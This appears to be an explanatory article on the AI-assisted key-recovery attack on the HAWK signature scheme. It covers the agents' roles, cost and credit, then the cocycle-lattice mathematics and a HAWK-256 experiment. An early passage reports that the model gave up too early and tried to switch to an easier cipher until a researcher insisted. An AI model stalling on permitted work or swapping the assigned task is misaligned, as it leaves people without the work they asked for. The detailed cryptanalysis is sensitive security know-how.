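Anthropic's announcement doesn't identify the idea. It was presumably the use of the map from ζ to −ζ, because Straznickas and Weis present this symmetry as the ingredient that earlier attacks on module-LIP had lacked. Anthropic also doesn't explain why the first agent gave up. The agent may have stopped at the most obvious equation for this symmetry, which would have made the idea look hopeless, because that equation has infinitely many solutions and, as Straznickas and Weis put it, "pins down nothing" on its own. It becomes useful only together with two further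 conditions that an attacker can check from the public key.

The episode suggests that running several agents on one problem can help, because if one wrongly drops a good idea, another can pick it up. This model tended to give up too early. In Anthropic's companion work on a weakened version of the AES cipher, it first responded that no improvement was possible, and a person had to tell it to keep trying. With HAWK, another copy of the model revived the dropped idea. But this is a single example from a successful search, and Anthropic has not said how often its agents revived bad ideas, or whether one agent working alone would have returned to the good one.

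### Sixty hours and $100,000

The 60 hours cover finding, developing and verifying the attack. Anthropic estimates the cost at roughly $100,000 in API usage, the price an outside customer would pay for the same computation. *Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's own expense was probably much lower. The estimate leaves out the salaries of the people involved.

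These figures work out to about $1,700 an hour, which is a lot for one copy of a model. The model wrote a billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) during the AES work, which also cost about $100,000. If the HAWK agents wrote about as many, they averaged more than 4,000 tokens a second. No single copy of a large model writes that fast, so dozens of agents were probably working for much of the time, though Anthropic has not given the number.

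The $100,000 is the cost of one successful search, not the usual cost of finding a new attack on a signature scheme. The announcement does not report how many other schemes Anthropic's researchers had tried by then, or how much they spent on failed attempts.

Anthropic contrasts the 60 hours with the two years of expert review that HAWK had survived. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had other work to do and spread their attention over dozens of candidates, while the agents could start from what the experts had written. Still, the theorem of van Gent and Pulles had been public for about a year, and nobody had published the extra symmetry it required.

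### Who did what

The operator knew theoretical computer science but did not specialise in lattice cryptography. According to Anthropic, the agents worked mostly independently, and the operator's input was limited to project management, such as advice on how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking results by computer.

In their disclosure, Straznickas and Weis write that most of the paper's mathematical discoveries were "AI-assisted". They say their own contribution was mainly to direct, organise and verify the AI's work. AI also helped write the paper, which they reviewed and edited.

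Anthropic has described the model's independence in several ways. In its announcement, it says that Mythos Preview achieved both the HAWK and the AES results "mostly autonomously". In the passage about HAWK alone, it says the model worked "semi-autonomously", with occasional human guidance, and it uses "fully autonomously" only for AES. The security company Qtonic Quantum (2026) quotes the notice on NIST's mailing list, which describes the model as working "with minimal technical guidance from people".

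The stronger wording is believable for the mathematics, because specialists had looked for weaknesses in HAWK for years without finding this one, and a newcomer to the field is unlikely to have given the agents the answer. "AI-assisted" is, if anything, too weak, since it normally describes work that a person does with some help. "Semi-autonomously" is a better description of the project as a whole, because a person set up the harness, kept the agents organised and had to be convinced that the result was right.

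Nontechnical guidance can also affect whether the model succeeds. In the AES work, the model proposed switching to an easier cipher, and the researcher refused. The refusal contained no mathematics, but it kept the model on the problem it eventually solved, and without it there might have been no result. Anthropic has not said whether anything similar happened with HAWK, or whether a person or the model chose HAWK as the target.

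Some early commentary made the operator's role look clearer than it is. Anthropic published prompts only from the AES work, in which a researcher urges the model to look for something worth publishing, and these are not evidence of what the HAWK operator typed. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) quoted them alongside the 60-hour figure, which comes from the HAWK work. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), used them to illustrate how Anthropic obtained both results.

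In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) is sceptical of the impression AI companies give that research is done with single prompts. Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University, used two other models to test a different proposed attack on HAWK, and needed perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours. He broke the job into small steps and checked each one. Anthropic's account implies that its operator intervened far less, but the company has not said how often.

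### What Anthropic has not released

A transcript would settle many of these questions. For AES, Anthropic released a document with the model's chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons, from the session that produced the main idea. For HAWK, Anthropic's announcement links only to the paper. The paper points to a public code release, which Straznickas and Weis describe as the attack program and scripts that check the paper's lemmas. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the release also includes two public keys that Anthropic attacked. Anyone can use this material to check that the attack works, but not to find out how the agents came up with it.

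The AES document is a poor substitute. *Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost* describes it as a version that Mythos had edited. The session it covers begins with an agent reading what earlier agents had found. Anthropic describes agents working side by side on HAWK, but the AES document shows no sign of this.

Anthropic is therefore the only source for the account of the two agents and for the claim that the operator gave no mathematical help, although the operator's background makes that claim plausible. Repeating the experiment would be difficult because few outsiders have had access to Mythos Preview, and a fair test would now need a model that had never seen the published attack.

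### Credit for the ingredients

The paper lists only Straznickas and Weis as authors, not the model. They thank HAWK's designers, naming Thomas Pornin, for checking the work and especially for advice on crediting some of the attack's components. They add that proper attribution is "something AI-assisted work makes more difficult".

They don't elaborate, but the reason is probably that a language model has absorbed much of the field's literature in training and can use a technique without recording its source, whereas a researcher usually remembers which paper a borrowed technique came from. An operator from outside the field may not recognise it either. HAWK's designers were well placed to help, because Ducas and Pulles had each written or co-written work that the attack uses.

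Straznickas and Weis credit Ducas with the algorithm that finds the short vectors, and van Gent and Pulles with the step from an automorphism to a key. The proof that Ducas's algorithm also works on the new lattice adapts a method Bambury and Nguyen published in 2024. Straznickas and Weis present the use of the map from ζ to −ζ, and the lattice they build from it, as new. They do not say which credits they added or changed after hearing from the designers.

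Several cryptographers have stressed that much of the attack already existed. Saarinen wrote that the HAWK team knew most of the ingredients well, and Green wrote that the attack extends familiar tools without fundamentally new mathematics. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says that, in hindsight, only one modest step was missing. Ducas argues in the same article that a final step is often easier because "you know where you want to go", and that finding the right direction is harder. To support this, the article reports that a human reached similar results later that week, but it doesn't name the person or say whether they had already seen the attack.

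Ducas is right that people supplied the direction. Van Gent and Pulles had already said what to look for and proved how useful it would be, so the HAWK result is weak evidence that a model could come up with a line of attack nobody had proposed. But "modest" is a judgement made in hindsight, because in 2025 van Gent and Pulles took their own theorem mainly as a sign that another automorphism would be hard to find.

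## The symmetry and the public lattice that contains it

Van Gent and Pulles had proved that a single nontrivial automorphism of HAWK's lattice would halve the dimension of an attack, but nobody knew how to get one from a public key. The automorphism that Straznickas and Weis use is simple for anyone who holds the secret key. In the hidden coordinates, every lattice vector is a pair of polynomials. The automorphism flips the sign of the coefficient of each odd power of ζ and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, which gives another lattice vector of the same length. Applying it twice restores the original vector. The only trivial automorphisms with this property are the identity and multiplication by −1, so the flip is nontrivial.

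An attacker sees only the public coordinates, where carrying out the flip requires an unknown matrix V that depends on the secret key. Straznickas and Weis found a lattice that anyone can compute from the public key and that has V among its shortest vectors. They call it the cocycle lattice. Its rank is n, while HAWK's lattice has rank 2n.

### Three substitutions that undo themselves

The only rule for ζ is that ζⁿ = −1. Every odd power of ζ satisfies the same rule, so replacing ζ with one of its odd powers throughout a calculation keeps every sum and product correct. HAWK-512 has 512 such substitutions, counting the one that changes nothing. Only three others restore the original when applied twice: complex conjugation c, which replaces ζ with 1/ζ; τ, which replaces ζ with −ζ; and their product σ, which replaces ζ with −1/ζ.

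For n = 4, they act on a polynomial a₀ + a₁ζ + a₂ζ² + a₃ζ³ as follows.

| | Replaces ζ with | New coefficients | Leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1/ζ | a₀, −a₃, −a₂, −a₁ | combinations of 1 and ζ − ζ³ |
| τ | −ζ | a₀, −a₁, a₂, −a₃ | combinations of 1 and ζ² |
| σ | −1/ζ | a₀, a₃, −a₂, a₁ | combinations of 1 and ζ + ζ³ |

Here ζ can stand for the complex number (1 + i)/√2, so ζ² = i, ζ − ζ³ = √2, and ζ + ζ³ = i√2. Conjugation keeps √2 and changes the sign of i, while τ keeps i and changes the sign of √2. Their product σ changes both signs, so it keeps i√2.

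For any n, τ leaves unchanged exactly the polynomials in ζ². These form the number system of the HAWK version with half the ring degree, so HAWK-512's number system contains HAWK-256's. The numbers that c leaves unchanged are all real.

The public key Q = B\*B is defined using conjugation, and earlier attacks on module-LIP relied on conjugation alone. In 2002, Gentry and Szydlo suggested extending their method to a related problem, but only where the involution is complex conjugation. The map τ was already known, and Saarinen describes the attack as combining two well-known involutions. But the definition of the public key doesn't use τ, so an attacker has to find a way to introduce it.

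### What V measures

Applying τ to a matrix means applying it to every entry. Straznickas and Weis define

V = B⁻¹τ(B).

If B contained only even powers of ζ, τ(B) would equal B, and V would be the identity matrix I. For other keys, V describes how B differs from τ(B).

The toy key from the plane, with entries 5, 3, 8 and 5, contains no ζ at all, so its V is I. A slightly richer example has n = 4 and a secret key B with rows (1, ζ) and (0, 1). A real key generator would reject anything so short, but its determinant is 1, as HAWK requires. The matrices are:

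| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key B | 1, ζ | 0, 1 |
| τ(B) | 1, −ζ | 0, 1 |
| B⁻¹ | 1, −ζ | 0, 1 |
| V = B⁻¹τ(B) | 1, −2ζ | 0, 1 |
| Public key Q | 1, ζ | 1/ζ, 2 |

An attacker needs only V to carry out the sign flip in public coordinates. A vector with public coordinates x has hidden coordinates Bx, which the flip turns into τ(Bx) = τ(B)τ(x). Multiplying by B⁻¹ converts the result back to public coordinates and gives Vτ(x). The attacker can compute τ(x) without any secret.

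In the example, take x = (0, 1). The hidden vector is (ζ, 1), and the flip changes it to (−ζ, 1), whose public coordinates are (−2ζ, 1). The formula Vτ(x) gives the same coordinates directly. The squared length under Q is 2 before and after the flip, as it should be for a symmetry.

The definition of V uses B, so the attacker can't simply calculate it. But V satisfies two equations that do not mention B.

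### The inverse condition

Applying τ to V swaps the roles of B and τ(B), since applying τ twice changes nothing:

τ(V) = τ(B)⁻¹B = V⁻¹.

Number theorists call a matrix with this property a cocycle, hence the lattice's name. The property is far too weak to identify V, because A⁻¹τ(A) has it for any invertible matrix A. The equation that defines it is also inconvenient to solve, because the entries of an inverse generally involve products and quotients of the unknowns.

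HAWK's keys have determinant 1, which removes the second difficulty. V then has determinant 1 too, and the inverse of a 2×2 matrix with determinant 1 needs no multiplication or division. If the matrix has rows (a, b) and (d, e), its inverse has rows (e, −b) and (−d, a). For a matrix Y of any determinant, this rearrangement is called the adjugate, adj(Y). Straznickas and Weis therefore replace the inverse with the adjugate and require

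τ(Y) = adj(Y).

This inverse condition is linear, meaning that the unknowns are never multiplied together. Comparing entries shows that e must equal τ(a) and that τ must change the signs of b and d, so b and d can contain only odd powers of ζ. The example satisfies the condition, since changing the sign of ζ in V gives the matrix with rows (1, 2ζ) and (0, 1), which is also the adjugate of V. The condition does not depend on the public key, so on its own it cannot identify a particular user's secret.

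### The Gram condition

The public key enters through a change of basis. B and τ(B) are both bases of the same grid, and their Gram matrices are Q and τ(Q). The attacker knows Q, and can find τ(Q) by replacing ζ with −ζ in it. Since BV = τ(B), V is the change of basis that takes one Gram matrix to the other:

V\*QV = τ(Q).

This equation has the same form as the lattice isomorphism problem, and it is not linear, because V appears twice. Moving one copy to the other side gives QV = (V\*)⁻¹τ(Q). The inverse condition now helps, because it allows τ(V) to replace V⁻¹. The star adds a conjugation and swaps rows with columns, and τ followed by c is σ, so (V\*)⁻¹ is simply σ(V) with its rows and columns swapped. The result is the Gram condition,

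QY = σ(Y)ᵀτ(Q).

This condition is also linear, and all its coefficients come from Q. It uses both involutions, c from the Gram matrix and τ from the definition of V. In the example, when Y = V, both sides equal the matrix with rows (1, −ζ) and (1/ζ, 0).

### From two conditions to a lattice

The unknown matrix Y has four polynomial entries with n coefficients each, which makes 4n unknown whole numbers, or 2,048 for HAWK-512. The two conditions are linear equations in those unknowns. The sum and difference of any two solutions are also solutions, so the whole-number solutions form a lattice. An attacker can compute a basis for it in polynomial time with the Hermite normal form, the whole-number counterpart of Gaussian elimination.

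The lattice contains V and infinitely many other matrices. Most of them are not cocycles, because replacing the inverse with the adjugate dropped the requirement that the determinant be 1. That requirement is not linear, so the attacker can't add it to the list of equations. Straznickas and Weis recover the requirement through the way they measure length.

Counting the squares of the coefficients in Y would be the obvious measure, but it would make V look long. The entries of V are sums of products of secret polynomials, so their coefficients are much larger than those of B. Straznickas and Weis measure Y by its determinant instead. The inverse condition ensures that τ leaves det Y unchanged, and the Gram condition ensures the same for σ, so c leaves it unchanged too. They define the squared length of Y as the trace of det Y, which in HAWK's number system is

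n/4 × (the constant term of det Y).

Each term in the determinant of a 2×2 matrix is a product of two entries, so this quantity grows like a squared length, and doubling Y multiplies it by four. B has determinant 1, so τ(B) and V also have determinant 1, and the squared length of V is therefore n/4. In the example with n = 4, it is 1, even though V has a coefficient of −2.

This value is the same for every HAWK key, so the key generator's check on the length of (f, g) cannot make V longer.

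V's fixed length also distinguishes the attack from earlier attacks on lattice schemes that used subfields, which are smaller number systems inside the original one. In 2016, Albrecht, Bai and Ducas attacked some versions of NTRU, a family of lattice schemes, by mapping the public key into a subfield. Kirchner and Fouque later estimated the computation required from the lattice's dimension multiplied by the logarithm of the secret's size. Moving to a subfield leaves that product unchanged, so it does not help at ordinary key sizes. Straznickas and Weis point out that no such trade-off applies to V, because its length does not depend on the size of the secret.

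### A secret map to a known lattice

To judge how hard it is to find V, an attacker needs to know the shape of the cocycle lattice, meaning the lengths and angles of its best basis. The public basis doesn't reveal this shape because it is long and skewed. Straznickas and Weis find the shape by comparing the lattice with the cocycle lattice of the trivial key, B = I. That key's secret is obvious, which makes the key unusable for signing but its cocycle lattice easy to describe.

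The comparison uses the map that sends Y to

W = BYτ(B)⁻¹.

If Y satisfies the inverse condition for the key B, then W satisfies it too. The Gram condition becomes W = σ(W)ᵀ, which is the Gram condition for the trivial key and no longer involves Q. B and τ(B) have determinant 1, so their inverses have whole-number coefficients and the map can be reversed without introducing fractions. Because both determinants are 1, W also has the same determinant as Y, and therefore the same length. The map sends V to BB⁻¹τ(B)τ(B)⁻¹ = I.

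An attacker cannot apply this map without knowing B, but the proof requires only that the map exists. The map preserves lengths and reaches every point, so the cocycle lattice of any HAWK key is a rotated copy of the trivial key's. The two lattices therefore have the same rank, shortest vector length and number of shortest vectors.

### The smallest case by hand

With n = 4 and B = I, the unknown matrix Y has 16 coefficients. Write its rows as (a, b) and (d, e).

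The inverse condition fixes e as τ(a), which removes four unknowns. It also restricts b and d to odd powers of ζ, which removes two unknowns from each and leaves eight in total.

The Gram condition, Y = σ(Y)ᵀ, requires a to equal σ(a) and d to equal σ(b). The table of involutions shows that σ fixes a only if a has the form x + y(ζ + ζ³). The entry b can still be any combination uζ + vζ³, and it determines d. This leaves four free integers, x, y, u and v, so the rank is 4, the same as n.

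The determinant is ae − bd. Because σ leaves a unchanged, τ(a) is the same as the conjugate a\*, so ae = a\*a. Similarly, d is −b\*, so −bd = b\*b. The constant term of a\*a is the sum of the squares of a's coefficients, and likewise for b. The coefficients of a are x, y, 0 and y, and those of b are 0, u, 0 and v, so the squared length is

x² + u² + v² + 2y².

This is the formula for a rectangular grid in four dimensions, with spacing 1 in three directions and √2 in the fourth. Its shortest nonzero vectors have length 1. There are six of them, each with x, u or v equal to 1 or −1 and the other variables equal to zero.

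For any other key with n = 4, the inverse of the secret map turns these six into the shortest vectors. For the example key, with rows (1, ζ) and (0, 1), the shortest vectors are the three matrices in the last column and their negatives.

| Nonzero variable | Trivial key | Example key |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | rows (1, 0), (0, 1) | rows (1, −2ζ), (0, 1) |
| u = 1 | rows (0, ζ), (ζ³, 0) | rows (1, 0), (ζ³, 1) |
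| v = 1 | rows (0, ζ³), (ζ, 0) | rows (−ζ², 2ζ³), (ζ, −ζ²) |

The top entry in the last column is V. All six matrices have determinant 1 and the same length, so an attacker who finds them needs another test to identify V and −V.

### The shape at full size

The same calculation works for every HAWK version. Each of the n/2 odd powers of ζ available in b contributes a direction with spacing 1, as does the constant term of a. The coefficient of ζ^(n/2) in a must be zero. The other coefficients of a form n/2 − 1 linked pairs, like the coefficients of ζ and ζ³ in the small case, and each pair contributes a direction with spacing √2.

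Up to an overall scale, the cocycle lattice therefore has the shape

Z^(n/2+1) ⊕ √2·Z^(n/2−1),

where Z^k is the whole-number grid in k dimensions and ⊕ means that the two parts are at right angles. The scale is √(n/4), the length of V.

| | Rank of HAWK's lattice | Rank of cocycle lattice | Directions with spacing 1 | Directions with spacing √2 | Shortest vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy case, n = 4 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
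| HAWK-256 | 512 | 256 | 129 | 127 | 258 |
| HAWK-512 | 1,024 | 512 | 257 | 255 | 514 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 513 | 511 | 1,026 |

Straznickas and Weis also prove that V is a shortest vector without using this box shape. The determinant of a nonzero Y in the lattice gives n/4 real numbers, one for each way of turning the symbols into ordinary numbers. These numbers are all positive and their product is a whole number, so the product is at least 1. Their average is at least their geometric mean, so it is also at least 1, and it equals 1 only if det Y = 1. The squared length of Y is n/4 times this average, so it is at least n/4.

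Choosing the shortest vectors makes up for the missing equation. Every shortest vector has determinant 1, so its adjugate is its inverse, and it satisfies the original cocycle equation. The linear conditions also allow many matrices that don't satisfy it, but all of those are longer.

The proof covers every power of two from n = 4 upwards. The released code includes a script that tests these statements exactly on random keys up to n = 32 and counts the shortest vectors by complete enumeration.

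The attacker can compute the lattice easily, but then has to solve a hard problem to find V in it, starting from a bad basis. Because the lattice is almost cubic, this is the same kind of problem that protects HAWK's own key, but in half as many dimensions. A version of Ducas's algorithm solves it using an SVP oracle in dimension n/2 + 1. Computing the new automorphism therefore still takes exponential time, but far less than the designers expected key recovery to take.

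### Why conjugation saves less

Much of this construction would also work with c in place of τ. The matrix B⁻¹c(B) satisfies its own inverse and Gram conditions, and it is a shortest vector of the lattice they define, but that lattice has rank 3n/2 instead of n.

The difference comes from the Gram condition. With τ, the condition involves σ, because the conjugation in the star combines with τ. With c, which is itself conjugation, the two conjugations cancel and the condition becomes QY = Yᵀc(Q). Since c(Q) is the transpose of Q, the condition requires only that QY be symmetric.

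For the trivial key, symmetry forces d to equal b but leaves a free. With τ, the Gram condition also requires σ to leave a unchanged, which removes half of a's coefficients.

| Free whole numbers | Any n | n = 4 | HAWK-512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an arbitrary matrix Y | 4n | 16 | 2,048 |
| After the inverse condition, with c or τ | 2n | 8 | 1,024 |
| After the Gram condition with c | 3n/2 | 6 | 768 |
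| After the Gram condition with τ | n | 4 | 512 |

For n = 4, the c version has the same length formula, up to scale, as a six-dimensional rectangular grid with spacing 1 in five directions and √2 in the sixth. In general, its shape is Z^(n+1) ⊕ √2·Z^(n/2−1). Mureau and Pellet-Mary reached a lattice of this shape by a different route, using quaternions, in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in HAWK*, dated two days after Anthropic's announcement.

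Once the cocycle equation is turned into linear conditions, even the familiar involution c gives a better attack on HAWK than any that worked before. By Straznickas and Weis's heuristic estimate, the c version lowers the blocksize needed for HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 to between 71 and 72 per cent of what HAWK's own lattice requires. This is slightly better than the 75 per cent expected from the ranks alone, because the √2 directions spread the lattice's points out and make its shortest vectors easier to find. In the same model, the τ version needs about 45 per cent for HAWK-512.

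The third involution, σ, works just as well as τ and also gives rank n. The other substitutions in HAWK's number system are not their own inverses, so they have no equation of the form τ(V) = V⁻¹ to turn into a linear condition. Straznickas and Weis looked for a replacement that would work with these substitutions but found nothing useful.

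## From the symmetry to a working key, and the test on HAWK-256

For HAWK-512, V is one of 514 shortest vectors in the cocycle lattice, and the attacker starts from a basis that reveals none of them. The attacker must find these vectors, recognise V and turn it into a working signing key. Straznickas and Weis prove that this takes only polynomially many calls to an SVP oracle in dimension n/2 + 1. Their released program does this for HAWK-256 in a few hours on one server.

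### Where Ducas's proof breaks down

The two-block algorithm of Ducas finds the hidden unit vectors of a rotated whole-number grid. Scaled so that V has length 1, the cocycle lattice is nearly such a grid, except that n/2 − 1 of its directions have spacing √2. Straznickas and Weis run the algorithm on it almost unchanged. They put n/2 basis vectors in a front block and n/2 in a back block, then alternate the same two steps as before. One step rearranges the first n/2 + 1 vectors so that the last sticks out as far as possible, and the other projects the back block to find a short first vector for it.

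The larger SVP instance is the one for rearranging, in dimension n/2 + 1, or 257 for HAWK-512.

Ducas's proof for a plain grid of dimension d relies on the fact that, as long as the front volume exceeds 1, projecting always gives a vector with squared length at most 1 − 1/d. This is false for the cocycle lattice.

The problem appears even in the smallest case, n = 4. The lattice has spacing 1 in three directions and √2 in the fourth. Suppose the front block consists of one unit vector and the vector of length √2. The block's squared volume is 2, so the algorithm has not finished. But the two remaining unit vectors are at right angles to the block, so the shortest projected vector has length exactly 1, and the algorithm is not guaranteed to make progress.

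Converting the cocycle lattice into a plain grid would avoid the problem, but Straznickas and Weis show that the usual conversions cannot work. The Gram matrix of a plain grid has determinant 1. Rescaling a lattice of even rank by a rational factor, or replacing it with a sublattice of the same rank, multiplies the determinant by the square of a fraction. The cocycle lattice has determinant 2 to the power n/2 − 1, and because that exponent is odd, multiplying by the square of a fraction cannot give 1.

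### Counting two steps together

In the example, the next step makes up for the lack of progress. The first three vectors are now a unit vector, the vector of length √2 and another unit vector. Rearranging them puts the longest last, because it sticks out furthest, and leaves two unit vectors in front. The squared volume drops from 2 to 1, and the algorithm can finish.

Straznickas and Weis prove that this always happens by bounding the combined effect of projecting and then rearranging. There are two cases.

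If the front block extends into any of the √2 directions, projecting still gives a vector of length at most 1, because n/2 front vectors cannot span all n/2 + 1 unit directions. Rearranging then produces a last vector that sticks out by at least √2. Together, the two steps at least halve the squared volume.

If the front block lies entirely in the unit directions, Ducas's original lemma applies within that part of the lattice, and the squared volume falls to at most 1 − 1/(n/2 + 1) times its previous value.

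The squared volume is always a positive whole number, so it must eventually reach 1. A short argument modulo 2 shows that the front block then lies wholly in the unit directions, so it contains n/2 of them. The back block supplies the last unit direction and all the √2 directions. A final series of shortest-vector searches, in dimension at most n/2, recovers all these directions.

Counting the rounds directly gives a bound that grows like n³, as in the 2023 analysis. Straznickas and Weis lower it to about n² log n by showing that each round also shrinks the logarithm of the front volume by a roughly fixed proportion, so a very large front volume falls much faster than the two cases guarantee. The same argument improves the bound for plain grids.

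The idea of measuring the two steps together came from Bambury and Nguyen's *Improved Provable Reduction of NTRU and Hypercubic Lattices* (2024), which extended block reduction to lattices nearly as favourable as the plain grid. The dual of a lattice consists of the vectors whose inner products with all the lattice vectors are whole numbers. Their result requires the length of the shortest nonzero vector in the lattice, times the length of the shortest nonzero vector in its dual, to be clearly below 1. For the cocycle lattice the product is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the result applies.

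However, Bambury and Nguyen's algorithm stops once it finds one short vector, which may belong to the dual instead of the lattice. The attacker wants V in particular, so Straznickas and Weis adapted the argument to find every shortest vector in one run. They note that an attacker could instead repeat the 2024 algorithm and remove each vector it finds, so the repaired proof does more neatly what published methods could already do.

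### Recognising V by parity

The attacker now has n + 2 candidates. Of these, only V and −V equal the identity matrix I modulo 2, meaning that each of their coefficients has the same parity as the corresponding coefficient of I.

τ only changes signs, which does not affect parity, so B and τ(B) agree modulo 2. Therefore V = B⁻¹τ(B) agrees with B⁻¹B = I modulo 2. For the trivial key, every other shortest vector has zeros on its diagonal, so it differs from I modulo 2. The secret map from the trivial key's lattice to the attacker's lattice preserves that difference.

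The example key from the previous section, with rows (1, ζ) and (0, 1), has these candidates, along with their negatives:

| Candidate | Modulo 2 | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| rows (1, −2ζ), (0, 1) | rows (1, 0), (0, 1) | yes |
| rows (1, 0), (ζ³, 1) | rows (1, 0), (ζ³, 1) | no |
| rows (−ζ², 2ζ³), (ζ, −ζ²) | rows (ζ², 0), (ζ, ζ²) | no |

The candidate that passes is V. For HAWK-512, the check looks at 2,048 coefficients per candidate, which takes almost no time.

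The attacker needs an exact shortest vector of the cocycle lattice and cannot save effort by finding one that is only nearly shortest. Any matrix Y in the lattice defines a map that sends x to Yτ(x), and applying this map twice multiplies x by det Y. The next stage needs nonzero vectors that the map fixes, and these exist only if det Y is 1. Only the exact shortest vectors have determinant 1.

### From V to a key that signs

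With V, the attacker can carry out the sign flip in public coordinates. This flip is the nontrivial automorphism that the 2025 theorem of van Gent and Pulles requires. The attacker then follows their method and keeps only the lattice vectors that the flip leaves fixed. In hidden coordinates, these are the pairs of polynomials that contain only even powers of ζ. Each polynomial has n/2 such powers, so the fixed lattice has rank n, half the rank of HAWK's lattice. The attacker uses linear algebra to compute a basis for the fixed lattice from V.

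For a general involution, van Gent and Pulles could show only that the fixed lattice has some directions with spacing 1 and others with spacing √2, and they relied on heuristics to search it. For V, Straznickas and Weis show that every direction has spacing 1, so the fixed lattice is an exact rotated copy of the n-dimensional whole-number grid. The original algorithm of Ducas therefore finds all the lattice's unit vectors, and its original proof applies. That algorithm works in odd dimensions, so the attacker adds one artificial dimension. The SVP calls are again in dimension at most n/2 + 1.

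In the example, the fixed vectors have the form (e − ζh, h), where e and h contain only even powers of ζ. Multiplying by B turns such a vector into (e, h). Up to sign, the unit vectors are

(1, 0), (ζ², 0), (−ζ, 1) and (−ζ³, ζ²).

Each of these is a column of B⁻¹ multiplied by a power of ζ. The attacker needs one from each column, and can test a pair u₁, u₂ by computing u₁\*Qu₂. The result is zero exactly when the two vectors come from different columns. For (1, 0) and (ζ², 0) it is ζ², so both come from the same column. For (1, 0) and (−ζ, 1) it is 0, so they come from different columns. The inverse of the matrix with these two columns has rows (1, ζ) and (0, 1), and is the secret key B.

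Choosing (ζ², 0) and (−ζ, 1) instead gives an equivalent key with rows (−ζ², −ζ³) and (0, 1). Starting from −V also works, with odd powers of ζ in place of even ones.

The candidates that fail the parity check also define nontrivial automorphisms. Their fixed lattices are plain grids with spacing √2, which contain no unit vectors, so Straznickas and Weis discard these candidates. They could still lead to a key, because van Gent and Pulles had already shown how to recover one from a vector of length √2, but discarding them avoids that extra work.

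### What the theorem guarantees

The main result, Theorem 6.1, combines these stages. For every power of two n ≥ 4, it gives a deterministic algorithm that takes any HAWK-n public key and outputs an equivalent key. The algorithm uses a polynomial amount of ordinary arithmetic and polynomially many calls to an exact SVP oracle in dimension at most n/2 + 1.

The theorem requires only that the secret key has determinant 1, as every HAWK key does. It involves no heuristic assumption, and it would still apply if a designer drew the secret polynomials f and g from a different distribution.

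The attack still takes exponential time. With a provable SVP algorithm as the oracle, it runs in roughly 2^(n/2) time, compared with roughly 2^n for running Ducas's algorithm directly on HAWK's lattice.

The practical side of the attack is heuristic. Estimates of the work for a given key size rely on models of how sieving behaves, and the prediction that BKZ would succeed at blocksizes below n/2 + 1 relies on a model of lattice reduction. The released program also replaces the two-block algorithm with faster methods that have no proof of success. If one of those methods failed on some key, the theorem would still hold, and anyone can test a recovered key to confirm that it works.

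### Which parts were new

| Stage | Known before 2026 | New in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Building a lattice that contains V | the maps τ and complex conjugation | the rank-n cocycle lattice and its shape |
| Finding its shortest vectors | two-block reduction, and the idea of measuring both steps together | a proof that one run finds all the shortest vectors of this lattice |
| Recognising V | | the parity check |
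| Turning V into a key | the descent from an automorphism to a key | the exact shape of the fixed lattice |

The cocycle lattice matters most, because without it the 2025 descent had no starting point. The repaired proof and the exact shape of the fixed lattice turn a heuristic attack into a theorem, but recovering keys does not require them. A program using the cocycle lattice, ordinary lattice reduction and the 2025 descent would probably have worked just as well.

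### The HAWK-256 experiment

Straznickas and Weis tested the attack on two HAWK-256 public keys from the scheme's reference key generator. The program follows the overall structure of the proof, with a shortcut after each main discovery.

The attack first builds the cocycle lattice, which has rank 256, and improves its basis with LLL and BKZ. A sieve then searches for shortest vectors. The sieve dimension never exceeded 118, compared with 129 in the theorem. HAWK's designers had estimated that an attack on HAWK-256 would need a blocksize of 211.

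A sieve finds some of the shortest vectors long before it finds them all. The cocycle lattice for HAWK-256 has 258 shortest vectors, in 129 opposite pairs, so the first two found are unlikely to include V or −V. The program can use any two shortest vectors other than V and −V to set up further linear equations, which cut the lattice down to a sublattice of rank 128. V and −V are the only shortest vectors in that sublattice.

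For example, when n = 4, the squared length of a vector is x² + u² + v² + 2y², and the shortest vectors other than V and −V come from u and v. The additional equations force u and v to be zero, which leaves x² + 2y². This equals 1 only when x is 1 or −1 and y is 0, and these two solutions are V and −V. In the HAWK-256 runs, finding V and −V in the smaller sublattice took only modest lattice reduction.

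The remaining shortcut avoids a second hard search. The vectors that V leaves fixed form a lattice over the polynomials in ζ², the number system HAWK uses at half the ring degree. The program therefore treats this lattice as a new HAWK public key with n = 128 and attacks it in the same way. It continues through n = 64, 32, 16 and 8 down to 4, then works back up to a key for the original problem. Light BKZ was enough at n = 128, and LLL alone was enough for the smaller sizes. Straznickas and Weis make no provable claim about this descent.

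The attack succeeded on every attempt. Two independent runs on one of the two public keys produced different but equivalent secret keys, and both secret keys signed messages that HAWK's reference software accepted as genuine. Two public keys are a small sample, but every HAWK-256 key has a cocycle lattice of the same shape, so there is little reason to expect other keys to be harder to attack.

The Hacker News reports that the program outputs a 592-byte decoded key containing signing material equivalent to the signer's. The signer instead stores a 96-byte secret key.

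### Running time

The paper gives the running time as "a few hours" on a single server with 96 cores, most of it spent on the sieve. The Hacker News reports a more precise figure from the released implementation, an expected 3 hours and 42 minutes from start to finish on the same number of cores. That is about 355 core-hours, or 15 days on one core.

Straznickas and Weis also timed the program on smaller instances, using a single core.

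| Ring degree n | Cores | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.7 seconds |
| 32 | 1 | 1.4 seconds |
| 64 | 1 | 19 seconds |
| 128 | 1 | 8.6 minutes |
| 256 (HAWK-256) | 96 | about 3 hours 42 minutes (expected) |

The smaller keys came from a reimplemented generator, because HAWK has no official versions of those sizes. BKZ alone found the shortest vectors up to n = 128, while HAWK-256 needed the sieve. Total processor time rises by a factor of about 2,500 between those two sizes. Because the method also changes, this factor is an unreliable guide to larger keys, but it shows how steeply the work grows even with the new attack.

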